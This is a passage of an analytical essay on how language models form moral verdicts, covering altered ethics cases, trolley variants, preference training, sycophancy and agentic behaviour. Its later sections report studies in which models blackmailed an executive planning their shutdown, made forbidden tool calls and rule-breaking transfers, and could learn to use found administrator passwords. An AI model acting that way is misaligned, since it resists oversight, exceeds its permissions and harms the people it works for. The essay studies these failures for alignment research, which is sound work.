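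Medical ethics falls somewhere between the loan and the trolley. Hospital staff sometimes treat children whose parents refuse a blood transfusion on religious grounds. They see what happens afterwards to the child and the family, and some write about it. A model's predictions about what follows when doctors override the parents may therefore rest on real outcomes. Those outcomes do not settle how much weight the parents' faith deserves.

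Discussion of car crashes can be far out of proportion to experience of them. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) notes that crashes are relatively rare in the data a driving system receives, so the system may not have learned how to respond to one. Self-driving vehicles have also revived interest in trolley cases, both within philosophy and outside it. A language model trained on this writing would be well prepared to debate whom a car should hit, but it would have learned very little from cases where a car had to choose.

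### Changing the facts of a familiar case

If a model's answer depends on the facts of a case, changing the decisive fact should change the answer. Shelly Soffer, Eyal Klang and colleagues tested this in *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025). According to Mount Sinai, the New York health system where Klang works, they gave several commercially available models puzzles and well-known medical ethics cases with small alterations.

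One was the surgeon's dilemma. In the original, a boy and his father are in a car accident, and the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is her son. The puzzle works because many people assume the surgeon is a man. The altered version states that the surgeon is the boy's father, but some models still answered that the surgeon must be his mother.

Another was the transfusion case. The researchers changed it so that the parents had already consented, but many models still recommended overriding their refusal. This is a mistake on any view of religion or parental rights, because the parents never refused. A doctor who took the advice might start a dispute with a family that had already agreed.

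The mistake resembles that of a model trained on fraud exercises in which the employee in charge was always innocent. In published discussions of the transfusion case, the parents refuse, since otherwise there would be nothing to discuss. A model trained on this text could learn to discuss overriding the parents when they refuse, but it could just as easily learn to discuss it whenever devout parents, a sick child and a transfusion come up. More retellings would not help, because they would also fit both rules.

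The researchers altered these cases to expose this weakness, so we can't infer from them how often a model misleads a doctor who asks an ordinary question. Other researchers have found the same pattern elsewhere. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on 149 altered versions of 25 well-known logic puzzles. The models often confidently repeated the remembered solution when it no longer fitted. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* describes medical questions that break up familiar patterns of text. In one, the patient has no brain, but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, still treated an abnormal recording of brain activity as a possible sign of bleeding inside the skull.

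Newer models still had the problem in June 2026, at least with riddles. Fascendini and colleagues used a riddle about a cowboy who rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that his horse is called Friday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes three days after Friday. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on thirty such pairs, and each model answered every item ten times.

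All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, averaging 50.7 per cent correct, compared with 84.9 per cent on the real ones. A hundred adults at Princeton did better on the altered riddles, with 80.5 per cent correct, compared with 50.5 per cent on the real ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell the least, and Claude Opus 4.6's was among those that fell the most. In about nine out of ten of their errors on altered riddles, the models answered as if the question contained a trick when it didn't.

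The memory test suggests that the gap in accuracy arises because models retrieve the answer to the original riddle. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it (odds ratio 1.43) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (odds ratio 0.76). Simple confusion about the wording would not produce this pattern.

Fascendini and colleagues argue that the models failed to check whether the question in front of them needed a trick, even if looking for one was a sensible bet because questions ending in "How is this possible?" nearly always have one. The adults read the same wording and mostly did check.

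The test's conditions limit what it shows about moral cases. No model used its extended reasoning mode, and the instructions asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. Riddles are also meant to deceive, unlike most moral questions. The best current models, given time to reason, might no longer override parents who had consented. A hospital could check this in an afternoon by running a few dozen altered cases on the model it plans to use.

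### Trolley variants

In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) instead kept the trolley problem recognizable and compared models' answers with people's. They gave 27 versions of the problem to 14 leading models, including OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The versions come from *Absurd Trolley Problems*, an online game whose players have cast more than 100 million votes. They prompted each model to act as an ethics expert and to answer yes or no without evasion.

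In the original case, 73 per cent of the votes were for pulling the lever, and every model chose to pull it. The models were also unanimous in four variants where pulling the lever saves five people but sacrifices someone or something else. The share of votes for pulling was 68 per cent when it would kill four other people, 57 per cent when it would destroy the player's life savings, and 74 per cent when it would destroy the *Mona Lisa*, but only 38 per cent when it would kill the player.

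Models can all give the same answer without strongly favoring it. If a model has learned that writers split 57 to 43 in favor of yes, and it always gives the likelier answer, it will answer yes every time. Models from different developers also learn from much the same web pages, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 14 strangers.

The self-sacrifice variant is harder to explain this way, because most players refused and every model accepted. This comparison is less reliable than it looks, since Ding and colleagues elsewhere put public support for self-sacrifice at 82 per cent. Neither a model writing that it would die for five strangers nor a person clicking a button in a game gives anything up, so we can't use either answer to predict what anybody would do.

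Across all 27 versions, even the models closest to public opinion sided with the majority only 59 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. A low score here is not much of a criticism, because some versions are jokes with no sensible answer and the public was split almost evenly on several versions.

The effect of the instructions matters more. Ding and colleagues repeated every question with prompts that told the model to follow a particular ethical outlook. The models pulled the lever in 66 per cent of cases with no outlook specified, 82 per cent under utilitarianism, which judges acts by the total welfare they produce, and 31 per cent under family loyalty. They said they would save a best friend at the cost of five strangers in 81 per cent of cases under family loyalty and 13 per cent under fairness. Although a model that follows such an instruction is doing what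 the user asked, the ease with which it does so suggests that it can still produce the many verdicts in its pretraining text after later training, and that the verdict it gives without any instruction is one of these.

The models are willing to pull levers, but they aren't consistent utilitarians. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave two language models and a group of people a range of dilemmas, and the models frequently avoided direct personal harm. In some cases, including the footbridge, people were more willing than the models to accept such harm. The standard pattern in the literature is to approve of the switch and reject the push, so a model that had learned the literature would be expected to do the same.

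### The same choice in other words and in pictures

Because the trolley story is so well known, Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025) also tested language models on an equivalent case about a crashing aeroplane. In *R.U.Psycho?*, which presents software for giving psychological tests to language models, they asked each model whether diverting the trolley is morally permissible, then whether it would divert the trolley, and then what it would do in the aeroplane case. Each model gave 750 answers in all. The table shows how often some of the models approved of acting or chose to act.

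| Model | Diverting the trolley is permissible | Diverts the trolley | Acts in the aeroplane case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 100% | 75.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 45.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Aya-23 35B | 2.8% | 30.4% | 100% |

Only two of the fifteen models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, gave the same answer to all three questions throughout. Qwen 2.5 72B always diverted the trolley but acted in fewer than half of the aeroplane cases. If it diverted the trolley on a principle of saving the greater number, it apparently did not apply that principle to aeroplanes. The smaller Qwen model nearly always acted but usually denied that acting was permissible, which is hard to defend on any moral theory.

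Replacing the trolley with an aeroplane did not shift every model's answers in the same direction. Aya-23 chose to act more often in the aeroplane case, so the results don't show that fame makes models more utilitarian. They also don't show which version a model got right, and a philosopher might find a relevant difference between a trolley and an aeroplane. All these models are now old, so I would treat the experiment as a demonstration of a method that anyone can repeat on a current model.

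The Moral Machine, an online experiment from 2018, asked people around the world to choose between groups of victims in trolley-style cases, and researchers have since adapted it for language models. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) varies the victims along six dimensions, translates the cases into more than 100 languages, and includes human answers from 130 countries for comparison. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that just changing the labels on the two options often reversed a model's choice. A study that uses only one set of labels may therefore report a preference for saving one group when the model is partly responding to the labels. Researchers need to test for this by varying the labels before they compare a model's choices with human opinion.

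In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) presented the dilemmas to six models as short texts, as images in the style of a sandbox video game with the description written into them, and as captions that the model itself had produced from those images. The captions help test whether errors come from the extra detail or from processing the image. Extra detail should cause errors with the captions too, whereas image processing should cause them only with the images.

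The first experiment varied the ratio of lives saved to lives lost from 1:10 to 10:1. With text, most models became more willing to act as the ratio rose. Llama 3.2 90B's probability of acting, for example, rose from about 0.1 to about 0.6. Captions gave similar results. With pictures, Llama's probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 at every ratio. LLaVA-v1.6-34B, a research model with little safety training, changed from almost never acting to almost always acting.

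The models transcribed the writing in the pictures with more than 95 per cent similarity to the original, so they could read the numbers, but the numbers often had much less effect on their choices. Yang and colleagues compare this to fast, intuitive thinking in people. That is only an analogy, and the results also fit a simpler explanation, that the models learned to weigh lives from written cases and had far less practice with drawn ones. The larger of two Qwen models was more consistent across formats than the smaller one, so the effect may shrink as models improve. None of the six models tested was among the most capable of 2026.

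### What a fluent answer is evidence of

Models usually give reasons for their verdicts, and the reasons sound mature. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six classic dilemmas. They rated the reasons on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scale, which runs from avoiding punishment at stage 1 to universal ethical principles at stage 6. About half of human adults reason at stage 4, which concerns rules and social order. About a fifth reason at the top two stages, compared with 86 per cent of the models' answers.

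The ratings barely changed from one dilemma to the next, whereas people tend to reason at different stages about different problems. The average was 5.61 for the trolley problem and 5.28 for a case about stolen food. Kasat and colleagues suggest that the models have learned the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally underlies it, and attribute this mainly to training after pretraining.

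The evidence for this is weaker than their wording suggests. Language models rated the answers by the kind of reason each one gave. Two answers rated at stage 5 can reach different verdicts for different reasons, so a model that always scores at the same stage hasn't necessarily ignored the dilemma. A person with firm principles might also score 5 or 6 on every dilemma.

Mismatches between reasons and choices are more troubling. Most models' choices broadly matched their reasons, but for a few, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, the reasons appealed to high principles while the choices fitted a lower stage. Ding and colleagues found a more direct conflict in their trolley cases. The explanation contradicted the answer 8 per cent of the time when the prompt specified no ethical outlook. The rate was 14 per cent when the prompt asked for deontology, the view that some acts are wrong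 whatever their results, often because the explanation stated a rule against harming innocent people but the answer was to pull the lever.

A student who asks about the footbridge dilemma will therefore probably get a good account of the debate, because the pretraining text contains that debate. The student can check each argument and may learn a lot from the answer. The verdict deserves much less weight, since a different opening instruction, or sometimes a different label on the options, could have produced the opposite verdict with reasons that sounded just as good.

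## What preference training corrects

Pretraining text contains several verdicts on the footbridge case, and the model learns to predict all of them. In preference training, a judge reads two answers to the same question and marks one as better, which is much closer to what Greene means by a trainer. Whether this makes a model's moral verdicts trustworthy depends on which questions the judges saw and why they preferred certain answers.

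### How a preference model learns from a comparison

Suppose an employee asks a model what to do about safety tests that he believes his firm faked. Answer A is to keep copies of the records and see a lawyer, and answer B is to mind his own business. The preference model scores the answers r(A) and r(B), and the difference between the scores sets the probability p that a judge prefers A. The formula, given earlier, is known as the Bradley–Terry model.

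If the judge picks A, the loss is −log p. With both scores at 0, p is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Training raises r(A) and lowers r(B), each in proportion to the slope of the loss, which has size 1 − p. That size is 0.5 at the start but only about 0.05 once A leads by three points (p = 0.95). Comparisons that the preference model already gets right by a wide margin therefore hardly change it.

Suppose ten judges see this pair and seven prefer A. The average loss is lowest when p is 0.7, which requires a lead of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The lead depends only on how the vote split, so it would be the same whether the other three judges were careless or thought A was dangerous advice.

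A preference model also has to score answers that nobody has compared. It can do so because it is usually a language model with a new final part that outputs a single number, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. What it learns from one pair of answers affects its scores for other answers.

A toy version shows what the comparisons can and can't teach. Imagine a preference model that scores answers on only two features:

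r = a × caution + b × loyalty to the firm

The preference model's score for one answer exceeds its score for another by a times their difference in caution plus b times their difference in loyalty. If the two answers in every training pair are equally loyal, b drops out of every loss, so the judges' choices have no effect on b and it keeps its starting value. When the model later compares two answers that differ only in loyalty, its choice depends on that starting value, not on the judges' choices.

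*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) looked for these differences in seven public datasets. Two of them, PRISM and Community Alignment, gave people the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether they engage with a subject such as abortion at all. Community Alignment had one model write four answers with diverse values, and these differ more in content. So a developer could collect thousands of comparisons about abortion and still learn little about which considerations people want a model to weigh.

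When the comparisons don't settle a question, a model's verdict can depend on what it learned in pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained preference models (also called reward models) on identical data, some built from Meta's Llama and others from Google's Gemma. They asked each model to name the greatest thing ever in one word, and had it score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. The Llama versions gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while the Gemma versions favoured words about love and relationships. The original language models already differed in the same way.

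With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed over the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Christian and colleagues needed about 100,000 comparisons or more to reduce it substantially, and preference models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000. One-word answers are very different from a verdict about fraud, and nobody chose these comparisons to settle how the models should value love and freedom. But a large amount of general feedback can evidently leave a particular value much as it was after pretraining.

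Comparisons aimed at one value can have a much larger effect. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a preference model trained on 1,000 pairs in which the harmful answer won also came to prefer harm on general questions unlike the training ones. A control version trained the same way on politeness did not extend its preference to such questions. Topic alone therefore doesn't determine whether a new question is close enough to the training questions to be affected. A thousand comparisons about one moral problem might affect verdicts on many others or on none, and a developer would have to test which.

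These scores can also become less accurate as the language model trains against them. The judges compared answers from earlier models, but the language model changes in whatever way raises its score and may end up writing answers unlike any they saw. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this loss of accuracy the reward-model generalization gap. For example, if judges chose longer answers slightly more often, the trained model may write answers longer than any judge would have liked. Developers can reduce the problem by combining several preference models, but *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes that exploitable blind spots remain.

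### What the comparisons are about

*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) examined which human values appeared in three public datasets from an earlier generation of models. A team of five began by giving one of seven labels to each of 6,501 entries from hh-rlhf, a collection of comparisons published by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Information seeking accounted for 36.96 per cent of the entries and knowledge for 30.75 per cent. Duty and accountability came next with 9.52 per cent, and justice and rights came last with 3.12 per cent, or 203 entries.

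The team then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on all three datasets. It assigned the justice and rights label to 1.76 per cent of hh-rlhf, 0.17 per cent of Alpaca GPT-4 and 0.04 per cent of OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons. The classifier's accuracy was about 80 per cent, and people who checked 500 of its labels found 84 per cent correct. That error rate is too high to measure such small categories reliably. In the WebGPT data, 0.04 per cent is about eight entries, which a handful of mistakes could produce or hide. The classifier also read only the first 128 tokens of each entry, and it applied the label in hh-rlhf little more than half as often as people did in their sample.

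A label identifies an entry's topic but doesn't show whether the entry poses a dilemma. One entry under justice and rights comes from somebody who wants to buy a slave, and another from somebody who sees no difference between hitting a dog and hitting a PlayStation. Few judges would find either hard. But a request for practical information labeled as information seeking might involve a difficult moral choice.

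The labels also don't show which way the judges corrected the model. The justice and rights share was 1.76 per cent among both the chosen and the rejected answers. Obi and colleagues found some chosen answers that were plainly bad, including one that went along with a request for ways to make society less beneficial to women. The rejected answer may have been worse, but the preference model still learned to score the chosen one higher.

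Hh-rlhf contains about 169,000 comparisons, so even 1.76 per cent of it is roughly 3,000, three times the number of harmful pairs that changed the preference model in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*. Coverage depends less on that percentage than on which questions those comparisons contain and how their answers differ.

Newer audits also find that many prompts seek information. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) sorted five open datasets by the task in each prompt. One dataset contained only code. In the other four, information seeking made up between 37 and 51 per cent of prompts, and mathematics was the next most common category overall. Because the categories were tasks, the audit doesn't show how many prompts raised a moral question. For example, a request for help with a letter dismissing a sick employee could count as editing.

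Movva and colleagues come closer, since they removed questions with objectively correct answers before looking for patterns. Many of the morally relevant differences they list concern whether the model should help with a request or state an opinion. In 9 per cent of hh-rlhf pairs, for instance, the answers differed in whether they engaged with a violent or illegal request. These pairs correct a model on what to do when a user asks for something bad, but don't obviously correct it on what to do when the request is innocent and the moral problem is in the files.

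All these datasets are public, but Djuhera and colleagues note that most leading developers don't disclose their own. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. But the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that outsiders can't tell exactly how the document affects data collection. So they can't use it to work out how often judges compared answers about whistleblowing, or which answers they preferred.

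Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the vast majority of the data that trained Claude 4 to be helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat without tool use. A model could therefore receive a great deal of correction on what it says but very little on how it acts when given access to somebody's email. Kutasov and colleagues think the lack of tool use in the data largely explains Claude 4's misconduct in simulated agentic tasks. Anthropic has since broadened its training, and Claude 4 is no longer its current family of models. The paper doesn't give the subjects of the chats.

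Reinforcement learning on coding and similar tasks does train models to act, but it usually rewards only success, so it can reinforce conduct that nobody has judged acceptable. For example, if a model fixes more programs by using an administrator's password it found in an old message, training makes it more likely to use such passwords.

Kutasov and colleagues don't think such training caused Claude 4's misconduct, partly because conduct kept improving during reinforcement learning in their experiments. But those runs used tasks aimed at harmlessness, so they are weak evidence about long training on code. The researchers warn that developers can't assume the usual safety data will carry over as well as before as training on outcomes grows and becomes more varied. They also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a faulty reward.

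### What judges approve of

Even when the data cover a question well, the training signal is only as accurate as the judges, who work from instructions and often under time pressure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that reasonable judges may disagree and that some reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. Movva and colleagues found something similar in hh-rlhf, where answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question were about 14 percentage points less likely to be preferred, although the evidence on a hard moral question may justify uncertainty.

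Judges also rarely see what happens when somebody follows the advice. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) describes how, in PRISM and Community Alignment, the person who writes the prompt also rates the answers. This helps because she knows her situation and what she wanted to learn. But in PRISM, the model that wins the first round writes all the later answers, so she has to choose before the conversation is over. If she asks whether to tell her sister about a husband's affair, she rates the advice before she has spoken to her sister. Unlike a neonatal nurse, who gets a test result, she has only her impression of the answer.

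People tend to like answers that agree with them. Researchers call the resulting habit in models sycophancy, and *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites work by Sharma and colleagues in which judges preferred sycophantic answers to correct ones at significant rates. Later training can make a mild preference of this kind much stronger. Christian and colleagues give the standard formula for a model that maximizes its score with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. For any two answers, it implies

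new odds = old odds × e^(β × lead in score)

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. Suppose a model agrees with the user half the time, and 60 per cent of judges prefer the agreeable answer when both are equally good. The lead is log(0.6/0.4), so the odds of agreeing rise from 1 to 1.5^β. If β is 5 (an invented figure), the odds are about 7.6 and the trained model agrees 88 per cent of the time. The judges' preference was 60 to 40, but the model's behaviour is now 88 to 12.

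*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues that no amount of preference data can cure sycophancy, because a choice between two answers can't separate "better" from "more agreeable". But a preference model could learn the difference if judges could check which answer was right and the data included enough pairs in which the right answer was the disagreeable one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes changing the training so that the model agrees no more than it did before preference training, but otherwise stays as close as possible to what ordinary training would produce. That would remove the amplification, although any sycophancy from earlier stages would remain.

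Sycophancy can lead people to approve of moral advice that harms them. A study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues found that even one sycophantic exchange made users less willing to repair a conflict with another person. Someone who has treated a friend badly may give a high rating to an answer that blames the friend, and then lose the friend. The preference model is trained on the rating, without any information about the lost friendship.

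Preference models don't always reflect their judges' views accurately either. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that the models preferred heavily structured answers 89.5 per cent of the time and longer ones 60.1 per cent of the time. A moral verdict could therefore score well because of its formatting. With vague or jargon-filled answers, the models' ratings differed from human judgments in more than half of cases. The paper traced these biases to imbalances in the training comparisons, and adding corrective examples reduced them somewhat.

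Judges in different datasets also have different preferences. On LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In hh-rlhf, engaging with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. PRISM's judges disliked answers that asserted definite opinions, and they disliked answers that declined to give an opinion on a controversial subject even more. They preferred neutral discussion, so a model trained on their choices would learn to present both sides even when one side had the better case.

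Movva and colleagues show how much a preference model's verdicts depend on the choice of judges. They trained a model on LMArena votes, and it picked the safe answer in only 8.9 per cent of a standard set of safety questions, when guessing would have scored 25 per cent. After they reversed up to 1,000 votes that had favoured unsafe answers over refusals, its score rose to 46.2 per cent, with no measurable loss in other areas. This small change meant overruling the voters, which the researchers could do only because they had a standard of safety that didn't come from the votes.

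Disagreement is common even outside such extreme cases. When Djuhera and colleagues checked the four general datasets with an independent preference model, it agreed with the recorded choice in only 70 to 80 per cent of pairs. If each pair has one better answer, either the recorded choice or the model is wrong whenever they disagree, so their error rates must average at least 10 to 15 per cent. But the answers in some of these pairs are nearly identical, so choosing the wrong one may do little harm.

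*From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a high average can also hide consistent failure for a minority of judges or on one kind of prompt. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether preference models can follow a user with unusual taste, using prompts written to ask for a particular style. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open preference model, averaged about 70 per cent. Style is easier to specify than a moral outlook, so preference models may not follow minority moral views any better.

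### When a model is the judge

Preference training still depends on human opinion when a model does the judging. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) observes that the usual methods all rely on human labels or on models that simulate them. A model judge can also be unreliable in situations that its own training barely covered.

Kutasov and colleagues seem to have run into this problem. They wrote simulated tasks that gave Claude Sonnet 4 a goal and an unethical way to reach it. A second language model, following written instructions, then selected about 10,000 transcripts in which Claude had not taken the unethical option. Further training on these transcripts reduced misconduct in similar tests from 22 to 15 per cent. When the team instead selected transcripts using scores from Anthropic's own preference model, the result was even worse, though they give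 no figure. They believe this preference model, like Claude itself at the time, was poorly calibrated on what counts as appropriate behaviour in such tasks.

We would expect this result if the preference model had learned mostly from chat, but it isn't proof, because Kutasov and colleagues report no separate test of their explanation and the two judges had different jobs. The instructed model only had to decide whether a particular kind of misconduct had occurred, whereas a preference model gives a general score that may also reflect clear writing or progress on the task. Still, a score that people found useful for ranking chat answers was a poor guide to whether an agent behaved well.

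De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tried to improve moral judgment by having a model reward its own arguments. They took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and used a logic program to check that nobody could fulfil both conflicting duties as encoded. A small version of Google's Gemma 4 wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from an assigned ethical outlook, then compared every pair of arguments in both orders, making 56 judgments per dilemma. Training then made the model more likely to produce the winning arguments.

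If the model's preference changed with the order, the researchers counted a tie. They therefore needed a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that allows ties:

P(argument i beats argument j) = e^s(i) / (e^s(i) + ν e^s(j))

Here s is an argument's strength, and ν is greater than 1. If two arguments are equally strong and ν is 1.5, each wins with probability 0.4, and they tie with probability 0.2. Setting ν to 1 removes ties and gives the ordinary formula.

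The model judged arguments reasonably well before training. When shown 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments in both orders, it gave the same answer about two-thirds of the time, and those answers agreed with human ratings 78.5 per cent of the time. The table compares results on new moral tests for the original model, the trained model, and the original model with four chosen examples of good answers in its prompt.

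| Measure | Original | Trained | Original with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party that is | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | not tested |

Training made the model more decisive but not a better judge of moral questions. The reward favoured words such as "must" and "should", and the model used them more. It became less likely to change its verdict when the order of the options was swapped, but it was as likely as before to side with whoever told the story. The share of pairs of human arguments on which it reached no stable preference rose from 33.5 to 47.3 per cent.

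De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained only one size of model and ran each version of the experiment once. They never trained against a separate, fixed judge, so we don't know whether the problem came from having the model judge itself or from rewarding good argument in general. The fable test also accepts only one moral per story. Still, the result is a reason for caution when checking a model by reordering its options. Failing that check is evidence against a model, but a model may pass only because it has learned to sound sure.

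### Could informed approval be the right standard?

Someone might object that comparing approval with correctness assumes the two are distinct. Perhaps a moral answer is correct exactly when well-informed judges would approve of it on reflection. Approval would then not be a stand-in for something else that preference training fails to measure. Greene's definition of a good trainer fits this view, since it refers only to the evaluators' values.

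This reply may be right about ethics, but it requires judges to know the relevant facts, including what tends to happen to people who take the advice. The person who blamed a friend approved of the answer before losing the friendship, and might not have approved afterwards. A developer could ask people to rate advice again a month later, or show judges what happened in similar cases. If the ratings changed, the original approval wasn't informed.

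There would also have to be enough judges, chosen from the right people. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset for testing models' understanding of ethics, notes that even if the agreement of everyone in a society settled what is right, its labels would not establish it, because only three or four people judged each example. If 60 per cent of a society would approve of an act, a random panel of three has a 35 per cent chance of producing a majority against it. If 80 per cent would approve, the chance is still about 10 per cent.

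The judges' reasons also matter. The reply doesn't cover approval that they would withdraw on learning that it came from the answer's length, flattery or position on the screen. Developers can test whether one of these features affected the judges' approval by changing it and asking them again. A moral realist would want more than reflective approval, since the slave owners imagined earlier might approve of their model after careful reflection and still be wrong.

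Informed approval also applies only to the cases the judges considered. They might spend a month on advice to employees who suspect fraud, learn how each case turned out, and agree on every answer. We would still have to ask them what a model should do when it finds emails that suggest fraud itself.

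## High-stakes agentic choices outside the training

When a model advises an employee about the payments for faked safety tests, the advice does harm only if somebody follows it, and the employee can show it to a lawyer first. But if the model finds the payments itself while reconciling invoices and acts on its own verdict, nobody checks that verdict before it takes effect. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) points out that people can filter or ignore harmful text, but a forbidden tool call (a command the model sends to other software) may do irreversible damage as soon as it runs.

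The model also gets the facts differently when it acts as an agent than when it gives advice. An employee who asks for advice has already picked out what matters and put it in one message. An agent opens files one at a time, and none is marked as important, so it may send the accounts to the auditor before it finds the emails about the tests. Famous dilemmas differ most from agentic work in this respect, since they state every relevant fact at the start.

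An agent may also have nobody to ask. The employee who assigned the work may be on a plane, or may be the person who approved the payments in question. A chat model that is unsure can ask the user and get a reply within seconds, but an agent that stops to ask at midnight leaves the job unfinished until morning. Training that rewards only finished tasks gives it no reason to stop.

### The same request with and without tools

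In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested whether being able to act is enough to change a model's conduct. They simulated a bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a rule against splitting larger payments. They gave two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, requests such as moving $2,000 to correct an internal error. The models received each request once without tools, so they could only reply in words, and twice with a tool for making transfers. The simulated bank blocked forbidden transfers in one of the tool versions and allowed them in the other.

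Without tools, Llama never proposed breaking the rules. With tools, it broke them or tried to in 63 per cent of plain requests, 85 per cent of requests that described the transfer as an internal adjustment, and 12 per cent of emergencies, its lowest rate. Mistral obeyed the rules on plain requests but broke them in 76 per cent of the internal-adjustment requests.

Yu and colleagues conclude that access to tools causes the violations. The experiment supports this for Llama, though refusing in text is a weaker test because a model without tools can't make the transfer anyway. The evidence is less clear for Mistral, whose written replies broke the rules in 18 per cent of emergencies, the same rate as with tools, although the paper's abstract reports perfect compliance in text for both models. Both models are also old by the standards of 2026, and every request concerned a bank transfer.

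Cartagena and Teixeira tested six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in simulated jobs with access to confidential records. The requests were improper, and most used a jailbreak, wording meant to get round a model's safety training. Every model ended some runs with a written refusal after it had already made the forbidden query. This happened 219 times even when the model had instructions to check that each action was authorized.

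Some of these refusals may be less contradictory than they look, because a model might decide not to pass on the records only after opening them and seeing what they contain. But it could already tell from the tool descriptions that the data were sensitive, and refusing afterwards doesn't undo its access to patients' files. A developer who has corrected what a model says about a subject therefore can't assume that its actions are corrected too.

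### The blackmail study of 2025

The best-known evidence about such choices comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", meaning cases in which an agent pursues its own goal against the people it works for. According to *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026), an overview in the Brazilian magazine Exame, the researchers put 16 models from different developers to work in fictional companies with access to email. The models then found messages showing that the company planned to replace them or that its plans conflicted with the goal in their instructions.

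In one scenario, the emails also revealed that the man about to shut the model down was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 of 100 runs of one version. The researchers had deliberately left the model few alternatives, so this figure doesn't predict how often it would blackmail somebody in an ordinary office. But it shows that a model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless could nearly always choose something its trainers would have condemned.

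Kutasov and colleagues report in a shorter version of their paper that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on this test. Haiku 4.5 and the slightly older Sonnet 4.5 had both trained on scenarios built like the test, so it was no longer outside their training. Sonnet 4.5's rate of blackmail was near zero. Anthropic trained the later models by other methods. According to Exame, it also acknowledged that a model's prior knowledge of the test could affect its score. Widely read articles about the blackmail scenario have appeared since 2025, and some may now be in pretraining text.

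### Why Claude 4 misbehaved

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the Claude 4 models' conduct. Training meant to make the models helpful, honest and harmless might have accidentally rewarded misconduct. Something they learned elsewhere, for instance from tasks meant to improve their abilities, might have generalized badly. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so the models never learned what to do in such a situation and fell back on the pretraining prior.

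The researchers now think that the gaps were largely responsible. They call the last part of this explanation reversion, and suggest that Claude reads the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and does what an AI in such a story would do. It probably learned from science fiction how such an AI behaves, and AIs in science fiction often behave badly. An inbox with both a shutdown order and proof of an affair does read like fiction. If this is right, the verdict comes from novelists who had no feedback on it, because no AI had faced such a choice when they wrote.

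The formula for preference training given earlier shows how a gap in that training could leave a model with the tendencies it learned in pretraining. Training multiplies the odds between two answers by e^(β × lead in score). Suppose the odds start at 3 to 1 in favour of blackmail over an honest reply, and β is 5 (both figures are invented). If the preference model scores the two answers equally, the lead is zero and the rate of blackmail stays at 75 per cent. If it scores the honest reply one point higher, the odds of blackmail are divided by about 148 and the rate falls to about 2 per cent.

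But a gap in the data doesn't necessarily make the lead exactly zero. A preference model trained only on chat will still give some score to an agent's email, based on what it learned from other answers. The formula's starting point is also the model just before preference training, which has usually already been trained on demonstrations. So the formula makes reversion plausible but doesn't show that it happened.

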